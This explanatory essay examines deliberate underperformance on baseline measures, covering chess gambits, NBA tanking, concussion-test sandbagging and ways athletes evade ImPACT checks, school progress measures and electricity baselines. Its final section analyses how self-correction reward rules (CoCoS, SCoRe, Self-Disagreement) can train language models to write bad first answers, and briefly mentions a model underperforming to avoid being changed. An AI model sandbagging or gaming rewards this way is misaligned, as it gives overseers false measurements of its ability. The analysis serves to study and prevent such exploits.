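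Players can also lose on purpose within a single tournament. In a Swiss-system tournament, everyone plays a fixed number of rounds, and organisers pair players with similar scores in each round. A strong player who loses early will therefore meet weaker opponents for a while. Chess players call a deliberate early loss or draw a Swiss Gambit. Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023) simulated tournaments under the official pairing rules to test whether it works. They ran their standard tournament, with 32 players and five rounds, 1,000 times.

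Under the initial assumption that everyone could predict every result, a five-round tournament offered about 12 opportunities on average for someone to finish higher by giving up points in one game. The typical gain was a little over two places. With eleven rounds, there were 54 opportunities, worth about three places each.

When they then drew the results at random, with probabilities based on almost 4 million real games, the opportunities nearly disappeared. Unlike most real players, the simulated player could wait until every other game in the round had finished, then simulate the rest of the tournament 200 times for each result she could choose. She gave up points only if doing so led to a significantly better final rank in those simulations. Even then, the gambits brought no gain on average. Simpler ways of choosing when to lose made the player finish lower.

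Cseh and colleagues considered only one player losing on purpose once, and they acknowledge that a cleverer method might find more opportunities. But the result makes sense, because the player gives up a guaranteed half point or point now, and the easier opponents help only if she beats them and the other results favor her.

A recovery after an early loss is poor evidence of a gambit. In 2019 the former world champion Vishy Anand lost his first game at a tournament on the Isle of Man and then recovered strongly, and commentators said he had played the gambit. But a player of his strength who loses the first game by accident gets the same easier opponents as one who loses it deliberately, and will often recover too.

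### Losing to get a better opponent

Losing on purpose is much more attractive when competitors know exactly what they will gain by it. At the 2012 Olympics, two badminton teams both tried to lose the same group match because the loser would face a weaker team in the elimination round. Officials disqualified players for trying to lose.

A team that is sure to advance from its group gives up nothing by losing its last group match, unlike a chess player, who gives up a point towards the final ranking by losing a game. In badminton, teams also already knew their next opponent. The organisers can remove that information by drawing lots for the elimination matches after the group stage. But if the draw ignores group results completely, a team that has qualified still has no reason to try to win its last match, so the organisers could reward group winners in another way, such as a longer rest before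 the next match.

### Draft picks for losing teams

American sports leagues give weak teams a kind of handicap by giving them early turns in the draft, where teams choose new players. A team with no hope of a title can then improve its future by losing, which fans call tanking. The National Basketball Association (NBA) sets the draft order of its weaker teams by lottery, and until 2026 the teams with the worst records had the best odds of the first pick.

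WTOP News' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) reports that five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the 2026 mid-season break, more teams than in any earlier season. The league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for keeping two top players out of the final quarter of two games. The Jazz still won one of those games, so officials who checked only defeats would have missed that case. Bellus (2026), in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*, adds that the league also fined the Indiana Pacers $100,000.

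In May 2026 the league's owners voted 29 to 1 for a new lottery, which applies from the 2027 draft through 2029. Sixteen teams share 37 lottery balls under the new system. The play-in listed in the table is a short tournament for the last places in the playoffs.

| Finish | Balls per team | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 3 | 8.1% |
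| Ninth and tenth in each half of the league | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the play-in games between seventh and eighth | 1 | 2.7% |

A team with the third-worst record can now raise its chance of the first pick by half if it wins enough to climb one place. Between fourth-worst and tenth-worst, extra losses do not change the odds. But the rule gives some better teams a new reason to lose. A team in tenth place in its half of the league has a 5.4% chance of the first pick, which rises to 8.1% if it drops out of the play-in. Many teams would not give up their hope of reaching the playoffs for 2.7 percentage points, but one with injured stars might.

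The bottom three teams also cannot pick later than 12th, while other teams in the lottery can fall to 16th. A team that mainly wants to avoid a very late pick could still prefer to finish in the bottom three.

NBC Sports' *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new ‘3-2-1’ lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal* (2026) also reports that no team can get the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row, which reduces the reward for tanking season after season. The league can also fine a team up to $10 million, take away lottery balls or make it give up picks. Bellus takes bookmakers' forecasts for the new season as a sign that teams will be more evenly matched, but the bookmakers made those forecasts before anyone could see how teams would respond.

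### What the safeguards cost honest players

| Safeguard | How a player can still hold back | Honest player it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the best results | Do badly nearly every time | One whose results vary widely |
| Caps on how fast an allowance can grow | Wait until the old results expire | One who suddenly gets worse |
| Rating floors | Stay just above the floor | One in long-term decline |
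| A committee's discretion | Keep the record believable | One with an unusual record |
| Penalties | Hide the lack of effort | One who looks as if he isn't trying |

Counting only the best results puts erratic players at a disadvantage in head-to-head matches. Suppose two golfers both average 14 over twenty rounds. One scores 14 every time and gets an index of 14. The other has eight rounds of 10 and twelve of about 16.7, and gets an index of 10. If they play each other, the steady golfer receives 4 strokes, so he wins twelve times in twenty and ties the other eight. The erratic player does better in a large field, where a very good day may win the prize and a bad day is no worse than finishing in the middle.

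Caps hurt a player more the faster his ability falls. A golfer who plays to a handicap of 10 and then injures a shoulder may play to 20 for the rest of the season, but the hard cap holds his index at 15, leaving him 5 strokes short in every match. The USGA lets the club's committee lift the caps for injury or illness, which solves his problem if he asks and the committee believes him.

A floor can harm a player's opponents too. Suppose an ageing chess player now plays at a strength of 1500 but has a floor of 1750. Under the rating formula, an opponent rated 1750 should score 50% against him, but such an opponent will actually score about 81%. The older player has to compete in sections that are too strong for him, while his opponents gain rating points they have not earned. Some of them may then end up in sections that are too strong for them as well.

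Discretion works best when the evaluator can see more than the score, as the BHA's handicappers do by watching the race. It is riskier when the evaluator relies on a rough indicator. England Golf's trial, for example, could turn away an honest amateur who plays mostly outside competitions because she works at weekends. A right of appeal reduces this risk, and British trainers can appeal against a horse's rating.

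Penalties don't change honest competitors' allowances, but the evaluator has to show that someone held back. This is easier when the act is visible, such as when a jockey never asks his horse for an effort or a coach benches his best players in a close game. Even then, the jockey may have felt that the horse was lame, and the players may have been hurt. It is harder when a golfer misses a short putt on purpose, because there is almost no visible evidence.

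The NBA's new draft odds hurt the teams that the draft was meant to help. A team that is the worst in the league without losing on purpose now has a smaller chance of getting the best new player than each of seven better teams.

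## Protecting a first test that later tests are compared with

A golf handicap is calculated from recent rounds, so a golfer who plays badly on purpose to raise it must keep doing so. Some evaluators instead take one measurement at the start and compare later results with it for a season or longer. An agent that deliberately scores too low on that first test makes every later comparison off by the same amount, without having to underperform again.

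### Why an athlete might want a low first score

Many teams test their players' memory and reaction speed before the season. A player who then suffers a concussion, a brain injury usually caused by a blow, takes the test again. A clear drop in his score is a reason to keep him out of play, since another blow is more dangerous while the brain is still recovering.

In 2011 Peyton Manning, then quarterback of the Indianapolis Colts, described the baseline concussion test used in American professional football. Players looked at 20 pictures, turned the paper over and drew them from memory, then did the same with 20 words. A player who did worse after a concussion could not play. "So I just try to do badly on the first test," he said, according to *Manning admits underperforming on baseline concussion tests*. Two days later he said he had been joking to entertain a crowd of about 100 people, as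 *Colts QB Manning says concussion-test remark made in jest* reports. His remark shows why a player might underperform on purpose, but it is poor evidence that he did so himself. Matt Bowen, a former player, wrote that he had deliberately missed questions on the test every off-season, and called it a bad move.

Suppose a player can score 80, a concussion would lower his score by 15 points, and the team doctor keeps out anyone whose score falls by more than 10. If he does his best before the season, a concussion takes his score from 80 to 65 and he sits out. If he deliberately scores 74 instead, a later score of 65 is a drop of only 9, and he plays. He gives up just 6 points on a test that offers no reward for a high score. Playing with a concussion puts his brain at risk, but he may discount that risk heavily when his place in the team is at stake.

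### How built-in checks work

The most widely used test of this kind is ImPACT, a computer test that takes about 25 minutes. Its built-in validity checks flag results that are implausibly bad for a healthy person who is trying. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* (Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) lists five cutoffs. For example, the test flags a player who scores below 69% when learning a list of words, or below 50% when learning a set of designs. If there is even one flag, the report includes a warning that the baseline may be invalid.

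Another kind of check uses a task that an injury should not affect. In a different concussion test, people adjusted two circles until they looked the same size. Concussed and healthy people did about equally well, so *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* treats a very large error as a sign of deliberate failure. People who know the purpose of this check can evade it by matching the circles correctly and failing only the memory tasks.

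ImPACT's cutoffs have to be low enough to avoid flagging honest people with poor memories. A player who would normally score well can therefore lower his score a lot without being flagged, and one who needs to lose only 6 points will usually go unflagged.

### Volunteers who tried to beat the checks

Kristi Erdal, a neuropsychologist at Colorado College, asked 75 student athletes to try to do badly on ImPACT. She chose people who had finished their sporting careers because she did not want to help active players cheat. Eight of them, or 11%, lowered their scores without setting off the checks (Colorado College, 2012). They did somewhat badly on parts of the test and avoided very low scores.

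Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult*, compared people doing their best with coached and uncoached fakers. According to their abstract, ImPACT automatically flagged 60% of the uncoached fakers and 75% of the coached ones. An essay from The Hastings Center gives these figures as 70% and 65%, respectively, for what appears to be the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the coaching helped. When Schatz and Glatts added further indicators from the same test, they identified 95% of the uncoached fakers and all of the coached ones, and they concluded that such cheating is easy to detect.

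A later experiment suggests otherwise. In *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019) randomly assigned 40 people to underperform and 37 to take the test normally. The test's built-in checks flagged 20 of the 40 and none of the 37. The word memory check caught 40% of the fakers and the three-letter memory check caught 35%, while none of the other three checks caught more than 15%. Butler University, where Peak directed a health science programme, reports that the undetected fakers scored low, but not outrageously low.

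The gap between 89% caught and 50% caught is too large to be chance in groups of this size. The volunteers or their instructions probably differed. For example, Erdal's athletes were taking a follow-up baseline, so they already knew the test. ImPACT's *Sports Concussions and Sandbagging* says the checks flag a large majority of such attempts, but the company sells the test. None of these volunteers had a place on a team to protect. A player who does may prepare more carefully, or may click through the test carelessly and get caught, so the detection rate among active athletes is unknown.

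Evaluators can tighten the checks by flagging anyone with at least one overall score in the lowest 1% of the population. Raab and colleagues found that 65% of their fakers had such a score, so this rule would have caught more of them than all five checks together. But by definition, about 1 in 100 honest people also fall in the lowest 1% on any one score, so with five scores the rule could flag up to 5 in 100 honest people.

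Kathryn Higgins tried combining scores instead. She had 54 high-school athletes take ImPACT twice, once honestly and once while subtly underperforming, and built an equation from the four subtests that differed most. It identified every underperformed test and correctly classified over 90% of the honest ones. But she tested the equation on the same results she had used to build it, which tends to make any equation look more accurate than it is. She acknowledges this in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Equation makes it harder to 'outsmart' concussion tests* (2017) and asks for an independent trial.

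### Flags on honest athletes

*Invalid Performance and the ImPACT* (2013) examined 269 baseline tests from 159 players on a college football team over three seasons. The manual's criteria for an invalid test flagged 10.4% of the tests, its looser signs of sandbagging flagged 23.9%, and at least one of the two flagged 27.9%. According to the study, nobody had shown that people with the sandbagging signs were faking. Players who had received special education were more likely to be flagged, and some of their low scores may have been accurate.

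Petrossian and colleagues found a much lower rate among 39,140 college athletes and military cadets, of whom 1.7% had an invalid baseline. If the checks catch half of fakers, as they did in Raab's experiment, and everyone flagged was faking, about 3.4% of the group held back. The figure would be higher if real fakers escape detection more often than Raab's volunteers did, and lower if some flagged people were honest, as is likely. A diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) more than doubled the odds of an invalid baseline.

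The football team also tried two remedies. Before the last season, the players watched a video about the dangers of concussion and discussed why the baseline mattered, but the share of suspect tests did not fall. The staff then told the eight players with the most flags to take the test again. Seven improved, and five of those produced fully valid results.

The retest does not show that the seven had held back the first time. Since the staff picked the worst results, regression to the mean would produce some improvement anyway, and practice may have helped too. But the team mainly needs a usable baseline, and it can get one by retesting players without accusing anybody. The threat of a retest might also discourage cheating, a promising idea for which eight players provide little evidence.

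### Schools that gain from a low start

In schools, pupils take the first test, but the teacher or the school is rewarded for their progress. North Carolina judged its schools partly by how much pupils' scores rose from year to year. A good fourth-grade score helped the school that year but raised the starting point for measuring progress in fifth grade.

Suppose good teaching adds 5 points to a pupil's fourth-grade score, and 3 of those points last until the end of fifth grade. The school gains 5 points of progress in the first year and loses 2 in the second, because the pupil starts fifth grade 5 points higher and finishes only 3 higher. The school is 3 points ahead overall, so it has a weaker reason to teach well in fourth grade but no reason to teach badly. If the pupil instead scored 5 points lower in fourth grade without knowing any less, the school would lose 5 points in the first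 year and gain them back in the second. If the first score isn't rewarded, the school loses nothing in the first year and still gains the 5 points in the second.

Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tests for the weaker effort by comparing schools that teach different ranges of grades. A school that ends at fifth grade never has to beat its own fifth-grade results. A school that keeps the same pupils until eighth grade has those results as a baseline for three more years. If schools respond to the rule, the second school should put less effort into fifth grade.

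The two kinds of school may differ for other reasons, such as the families they serve. Macartney uses triple differences, which subtracts two further comparisons to remove gaps that would exist without the incentive. He finds what he calls compelling evidence of ratchet effects. The finding is about how schools distribute their effort, and it could hold even if no teacher told pupils to answer wrongly.

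England's older progress measure was easier to manipulate directly, because it compared pupils' test results at eleven with their own teachers' assessments of them at about seven. An all-through primary school, which teaches both ages, gained from a low result at seven. A separate infant school, whose pupils leave for a junior school at that age, gained from a high one, because it was the last result the school would get credit for.

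Results at seven tended to be higher in infant schools than in all-through schools, and junior schools tended to show less progress afterwards. Generous marking by infant schools, harsh marking by all-through schools, or both could explain this pattern, but so could better teaching of young children in infant schools. The comparison alone can't separate these explanations, but it was a good reason to distrust the baseline, because the government judged junior schools against marks they had no control over.

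In 2021 England made a new test compulsory in the first weeks of school, when children are four or five. Measuring from entry gives schools credit for the first three years of teaching, which the old measure left out. The test uses short set tasks that leave less room for a teacher's judgement, and schools do not receive the numerical scores. However, schools still gain from low scores, and their own staff still give the test. Each child's starting score is also less informative, since a four-year-old may be tired or shy that morning. Schools will also have to wait seven years for the comparison with later scores.

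### Electricity customers who gain from a high start

Some power companies pay customers to use less electricity when supplies are short. Nobody can measure what a customer would have used without the payment, so the company estimates this baseline from earlier use. The customer therefore gains from a high baseline, unlike the athlete, who gains from a low one.

Suppose a factory normally uses 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 4 and 5 p.m., and its baseline is its average use at that hour over ten ordinary days. The company pays 50 cents for each kWh below the baseline. If the factory wastes an extra 10 kWh at that hour on all ten days, at 15 cents each, it spends $15 and raises its baseline to 110. It then earns an extra $5 every time the company calls for a reduction, even if it only returns to normal, so it recovers the $15 after three calls.

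A factory with its own generator can raise its baseline without wasting electricity. The Rumford Paper Company's mill in Maine normally produced much of its own power. While New England's grid operator was measuring the mill's baseline, the mill generated less and bought more from the grid. It then returned to its normal generation and collected payments for the apparent reduction in its grid use. In 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, approved a settlement in which the company paid a $10 million penalty and gave back about $2.8 million.

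Rumford's meter readings were correct, so a more accurate meter would not have helped. The grid operator would also have had to check when the generator was running. This kind of baseline is easier to investigate than an athlete's, because there are records of a generator's run times and fuel bills, but no similar record of a player pretending to forget a word.

### Who gives the test, and what the agent knows

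An independent examiner is most useful when the person giving the test gains from a low score, as a teacher may. Independence does less to stop an athlete, who can deliberately answer badly for any examiner. But someone still has to check the warning flags for invalid results, and a team that wants its best player available has little reason to check them carefully. *Invalid Performance and the ImPACT* cites a survey in which only 51.9% of athletic trainers who gave computerised baseline tests checked whether the results were valid.

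Closer supervision may help too. The same study cites research that found poor effort in only 11% of high-school athletes tested one at a time with well-established tests. The football players took theirs in a group. The athletes and tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to supervision. Individual testing is also expensive, and even the mid-sized university in the study tests more than 200 athletes each season.

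An evaluator might also avoid explaining what the first test is for. In *Navigating uncertainty*, a paper on what parents know about concussion testing, one parent worries that athletes who learn how the baseline works will deliberately score low. But the secret would probably get out once a player had taken the test twice, and athletes and parents have a fair claim to know how a doctor will use a medical test.

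Using results from before the rule was announced avoids this problem. An electricity company that pays customers to reduce their use can take the baseline from last year's meter readings, which customers new to the scheme had no reason to inflate. But such a baseline becomes outdated. If a factory has since closed a production line, the company will pay it for a reduction it would have made anyway.

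### Taking more than one baseline

A second baseline makes comparisons more accurate for honest players. Suppose luck moves each score with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the doctor limits how far a score can fall so that he wrongly keeps out 5% of healthy players. With one baseline, he has to allow a fall of 14 points, and he will notice a real loss of 15 points about 55% of the time. If he averages two baselines, he can lower the limit to about 12 points and notice the same loss about 65% of the time.

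If a player spoils only one of the two tests, averaging the scores halves the damage. Using the better score gives more protection, as counting only the best rounds does in golf. But the better of two honest scores is higher than the player's usual score, by about 3.4 points on average in this example. Unless the doctor subtracts that amount, healthy players will tend to look as if they have declined.

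Repeating the baseline does not help when someone does badly every time. Of the football players, 56 took the baseline in two seasons, and 10 of them had a suspect result both times. If suspect results occurred at random, about 5 players would be expected to have two. Something lasting therefore affected some players' results. It could be a habit of holding back or a difficulty with the test, and the doctor cannot tell which by giving more baselines of the same kind.

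### Replacing the personal baseline with an outside norm

The doctor can also compare the player's score after the injury with the average for healthy people his age, instead of with his own first score. The player then gains nothing by doing badly before the season. To mislead the doctor, he would have to do well while concussed, which is much harder.

The cost is that the norm takes no account of how people differ. If e is the standard deviation of luck on one test and s is the standard deviation of ability between people, healthy players' results will vary around the two standards by

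personal baseline: √(e² + e²)

outside norm: √(s² + e²)

Luck affects both scores when a person is compared with their own first test, but only one when they are compared with the norm. The norm is therefore the more precise standard whenever s is smaller than e, or equivalently, whenever two healthy results from the same person correlate below 0.5.

In this example, the average is 70, s is 8, e is 6, and the doctor again wrongly keeps out 5% of healthy players.

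| Player | Chance of noticing a 15-point loss with a personal baseline | Chance with an outside norm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest on the first test | 55% | 44% |
| Lost 10 points on purpose | 15% | 44% |

The norm finds more injuries overall only if more than about a quarter of the players hold back by that much. For an honest group, the personal baseline is better. But this example implies a correlation of 0.64 between repeated tests, and concussion tests may be less consistent than that. *Invalid Performance and the ImPACT* cites two studies of repeated ImPACT scores, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.61 in one and 0.42 to 0.74 in the other. For scores with correlations in the lower part of those ranges, the norm would be more precise even if nobody held back.

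Studies of injured athletes give the norm some support. *The utility of post-concussion neuropsychological data in identifying cognitive change* (Echemendia, Bruce and colleagues, 2012) covers 223 college athletes who had taken the ImPACT test before and after a concussion. The later scores alone identified a significant majority of those whose results had reliably fallen. However, the researchers measured decline against each athlete's own baseline, so an athlete who hid his decline by deliberately doing badly on the first test would not have counted as a missed injury. A systematic review by Hattrup and Gardiner (2020) found too little evidence to show that personal baselines improve diagnosis.

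An average can hide large errors for particular people. In the example, the doctor keeps out anyone who scores below about 53.6. A player with an ability of 86 who loses 15 points will still score around 71, so the doctor will almost never notice. A healthy player with an ability of 54 has a 47% chance of failing. The norm also has to come from the right population. *Comparison of Urban versus Industry Normative Values* (Hunt and Byrd, 2024) compared ImPACT's published norms with the scores of 631 boys from an urban school system and found significant differences.

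Using an outside norm would have a much bigger drawback for schools. If the government compared every eleven-year-old with the national average and ignored where each child started, it would mostly reward schools for admitting children who were already doing well. Progress measures exist to avoid that. The choice is easier for an electricity company, which can compare a household with similar households that receive no payment. This works less well for a paper mill, which may have no close equivalent.

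Doctors still disagree about personal baselines. *Normative Data for Single- and Dual-Task Tandem Gait Performance in Collegiate Athletes* notes that American college sport still requires them, although they take a lot of staff time and norms have worked equally well on other concussion tests. In South Africa, some schools and sports organisations have replaced memory and reaction tests with a test of eye and head movements, a change that advocates argued for partly on the grounds that athletes can underperform on purpose. Shuttleworth-Edwards and Whitefield-Alexander (2026), in *Athletes’ optimal brain care at risk*, object that the new test has not been shown to detect concussion. They recommend yearly baselines where possible, but accept that a psychologist can work without one by comparing the later result with norms.

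They also describe psychologists discarding an unreliable baseline and relying on other evidence. A team can apply this generally by keeping the personal baselines that pass the checks and using the norm for everyone else. A player who fails the checks then gains nothing from his low score, while most honest players keep the more personal comparison. The rule is hardest on an honest player with ADHD whose low baseline was correct. If the doctor replaces it with the norm, the player may look injured after he has recovered, so he needs a way to show that the first score was real, such as a longer examination in private.

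## Rewarding an AI model for improving on its first answer

Developers can train an AI model to answer each problem twice and reward it for doing better the second time. The model then sets a new baseline with every problem, whereas an athlete takes a baseline test once a season. Because the model writes both answers, it also controls the score that its second answer has to beat.

Developers want this kind of training because models are often bad at checking their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. After each first answer, they told the model there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution, without revealing whether the answer was right. The model solved 52.6% of the problems on the first attempt and only 41.4% on the second.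 It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for a correct second answer, both answers got better, but the model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged. The obvious next step is to reward the model for how much its second answer improves on its first.

### What three rules pay

Let r1 and r2 be the scores of the two answers, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A developer could use any of these rules:

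improvement alone: r2 − r1

CoCoS: (r2 − r1) + g·r1

SCoRe, added up: r1 + r2 + a·(r2 − r1)

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCoS, a method for teaching small models to correct their own programs. CoCoS sets g to 0.5, so a good first answer gets back half of what the subtraction takes away. Kumar and colleagues set a to 10 in their method, SCoRe. The third formula gives the reward a model would get if the developer added up all of SCoRe's rewards and credited the total to both answers. SCoRe does not do this, but the total shows what the method has to prevent.

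| First answer, then second | Improvement alone | CoCoS, g = 0.5 | SCoRe added up, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −9 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three rules give the highest reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one. For any given second answer, a right first answer lowers the reward by 1 under the first rule, by 0.5 under CoCoS and by 9 under the third. By the test for two scores, the model therefore gets a higher reward under each rule if it holds back, as long as deliberately getting the first answer wrong doesn't make the second one worse.

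### How training can strengthen a bad first answer

A model does not have to notice any of this. In the reinforcement learning that Cho and colleagues use, an attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for the model's other attempts at the same problem, and less likely if its reward is below that average.

Suppose a model tries one problem four times under the rule that pays for improvement alone. Twice it gets both answers right, once it goes from wrong to right, and once it gets both wrong. The attempt that went from wrong to right earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Training strengthens everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the wrong first answer. The two attempts that were right from the start earned less than the average of the others, so training makes them less likely. After many such steps the model may write worse first answers. (A model that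 scores low through a whole training run because it wants to avoid being changed is a different case, since there the low score loses reward.)

Under CoCoS the same four attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. The two attempts that were right throughout match the average of the others, so training doesn't change how likely they are. It strengthens one wrong first answer and weakens the other by the same amount, so this problem gives no net push toward right or wrong first answers. The balance depends on how often the model repairs its mistakes. Here it repaired one of two, but if it had repaired neither, training would have favoured the right first answers.

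### Why first answers survived in CoCoS

Cho and colleagues varied g on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. With g at 0, the formula rewards only improvement, and training often raised the reward by lowering the first score. With g at 1, the formula reduces to r2, and the model did not learn to correct itself. With g at 2, it becomes r1 + r2, and training was unstable. They attribute the instability to the difficulty of telling which answer had earned the reward.

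With g at 0.5, the trained model solved 45.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. Before this training it solved 9.0% and 10.2%, but those scores are misleadingly low because an earlier round of training, which taught the model to write code in a usable format, had also reduced its score on these tasks. The original model, given three worked examples, solved 43.8% and 44.6%. The trained model's first answers were therefore about as good as the original model's, and most of the improvement over the original was in the second answers.

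It is not obvious why the first answers survived, since a right one still costs half a point. The likely reason is that the second answer depends on the first. This is an inference from the published results, which Cho and colleagues did not test directly. Of the 45.0% of problems that the trained model got right at first, it lost only 1.8 percentage points on the second attempt, so about 96% of right answers stayed right. Of the 55.0% that it got wrong, it repaired 11.0 points, or 20%. Counting each answer as simply right or wrong, the average pay is:

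| First answer | Average pay with g = 0.5 | Average pay with g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With g at 0.5, attempts that begin with a right answer receive more than twice as much reward as those that begin with a wrong one. With g at 0, they receive less, which fits the lower first scores that Cho and colleagues saw. On these figures, the two kinds of attempt would receive equal reward with g at about 0.24.

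The pressure to write good first answers was probably even stronger early in training. Before training, the model corrected only about 1.3% of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones, so a bad first answer brought almost no reward. By the time the model could correct a fair share of its mistakes, training had already taught it to write good first answers.

This protection could weaken as models improve. The table compares different problems, and the ones a model gets right at first tend to be easier, so its second answer would often have been right anyway. On a single problem that the model knows how to solve, it earns 0.5 for answering correctly twice and 1 for deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it, so a model that could do this reliably would gain by it. Cho and colleagues trained only models with between one and two billion parameters, which rarely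 made large corrections, so their results don't show that setting g to 0.5 would be safe for a much stronger model.

### Separate credit in SCoRe

SCoRe avoids the problem by never adding up the rewards. It gives each answer credit only for its own reward:

credit for the first answer = r1

credit for the second answer = r2 + a·(r2 − r1)

A right first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, regardless of the second answer. In the example of the four attempts, training would make both right first answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely. The large bonus for improvement affects only how the model writes its second answer.

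Kumar and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, they reward only the second answer and penalise the model if its first answers drift away from those of the base model, the model before this training. On MATH, they make this penalty ten times as strong as the ordinary one. In the second stage, they weaken this penalty and reward both answers.

Cho and colleagues say the tie guards against spoiled first answers. Kumar and colleagues were mainly worried that the model would write one good answer and then copy it. On the training problems, copying a right answer earns as much reward as correcting a wrong one, but a model that only copies can't fix its mistakes on new problems. Holding the first answers steady gives the model practice at revising them.

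After both stages, the model solved 60.0% of the MATH problems on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Most of the change came from keeping correct answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Kumar and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see what each one did.

| Version of SCoRe | First answer right | Second answer right |
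|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Without the improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% |

The improvement bonus raised scores on second answers by 1.8 points without lowering scores on first answers. Leaving out the first stage also made little difference to first answers, which suggests that separate credit protected them more than the tie did. Training on single answers gave the best first answers, but they were only slightly better than the full method's.

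On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the accuracy of first answers fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, while that of second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The fall amounts to only two problems, so it is weak evidence that first answers got worse.

These results do not show how much damage shared credit would have done. In one test, Kumar and colleagues set a to 1 and also credited the first answer with 80% of the reward for the second. The first answer's credit was then r1 + 0.8·(2·r2 − r1), so a right first answer still added 0.2 to it, and the model went back to repeating itself. They report no test of shared credit with a at 10, where a right first answer would have subtracted 7.

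Separate credit also has a drawback, because a first answer earns nothing for being a useful draft. Suppose a model sets up a difficult proof correctly, makes an error in the last line and fixes it on the second attempt. Its first answer earns 0, the same as an answer with no correct steps.

The penalty that ties the first answer to the base model can also fail. When Cho and colleagues tried it on their small model, the reward collapsed to zero. The model hardly ever revised anything. When its second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini. A penalty that kept the first answer from changing therefore kept the second from changing too. The reward did not collapse when they removed the penalty, or when they first trained the model to write second answers that differed from its first.

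### The exploit in Self-Disagreement

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research saw a version of this exploit in their own code, as they report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to respond sensibly when someone disputes its answer. The model first answers a question, then argues against that answer without seeing the correct one. Finally, it returns to its first role, judges whether the challenge reached the right answer, and gives a final answer.

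They point out that their reward pays for correcting a flawed first answer, so a model could write bad first answers in order to have something to correct. Their account of the exploit gives no figures for how far first answers fell. The reward they settled on adds up these amounts:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong
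- 0.4 for a correct ruling on the challenge
- −0.5 for giving up a right first answer and ending up wrong
- −0.5 for ending up wrong after a right challenge to a wrong first answer

They also penalise answers in the wrong format. Leaving out the format penalty and the 0.4 for the ruling, which the model can earn whether its first answer is right or wrong, the pay is:

| First answer | Challenge | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
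|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

In each column, a right first answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The two tie only when the challenge is also wrong and the model still finds the right answer, and both then earn 2. For the same final answer and ruling, spoiling the first answer therefore never raises the model's score, and it loses a point if the challenge is right. The model doesn't know in advance what the challenge will be, so it should expect to score lower if it spoils its first answer.

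The scores tie because the extra point for a right final answer after two wrong ones is exactly offset by the point for a right first answer. Abbasloo and Cheng also tried a version that gave only half a point for a right first answer and added 0.3 when the model corrected itself. A model could then earn 2.3 by going from wrong to right against a wrong challenge, but only 1.5 by being right throughout. Still, the model trained this way got 70.6% of its first answers right, compared with 71.0% under the main reward. That is a difference of one question on a test of 327, and each reward was used in only one training run. As with CoCoS, rewarding a bad first answer did not necessarily produce one within the length of the training run.

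Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks on the trained models. First, they compared first-answer accuracy at the same points in training and found that it did not fall. Second, they measured how often the final answer copied the challenge. This happened 69% of the time in a model rewarded only for its first answer, and about 40% of the time in models also rewarded for a correct ruling. Third, fewer than 2% of the answers had an unreadable format, so the models were not collecting rewards through malformed output. They acknowledge that a model that refused every good challenge would pass all three checks.

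The first check needs a comparison model because training tends to improve first answers anyway. A model could hold back part of that gain, and its first answers would still look better than before training. The researchers trained a second model on the same data and rewarded it only for a single answer, so it had no reason to make that answer worse.

| Model | Before training | Single-answer training | Self-Disagreement |
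|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 54.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0% | 37.0% | 36.9% |

The figures are average first-answer accuracy on nine sets of test questions. If Self-Disagreement had taught the models to hold back, their first answers should have been clearly worse than those of the models trained on single answers, and they were not.

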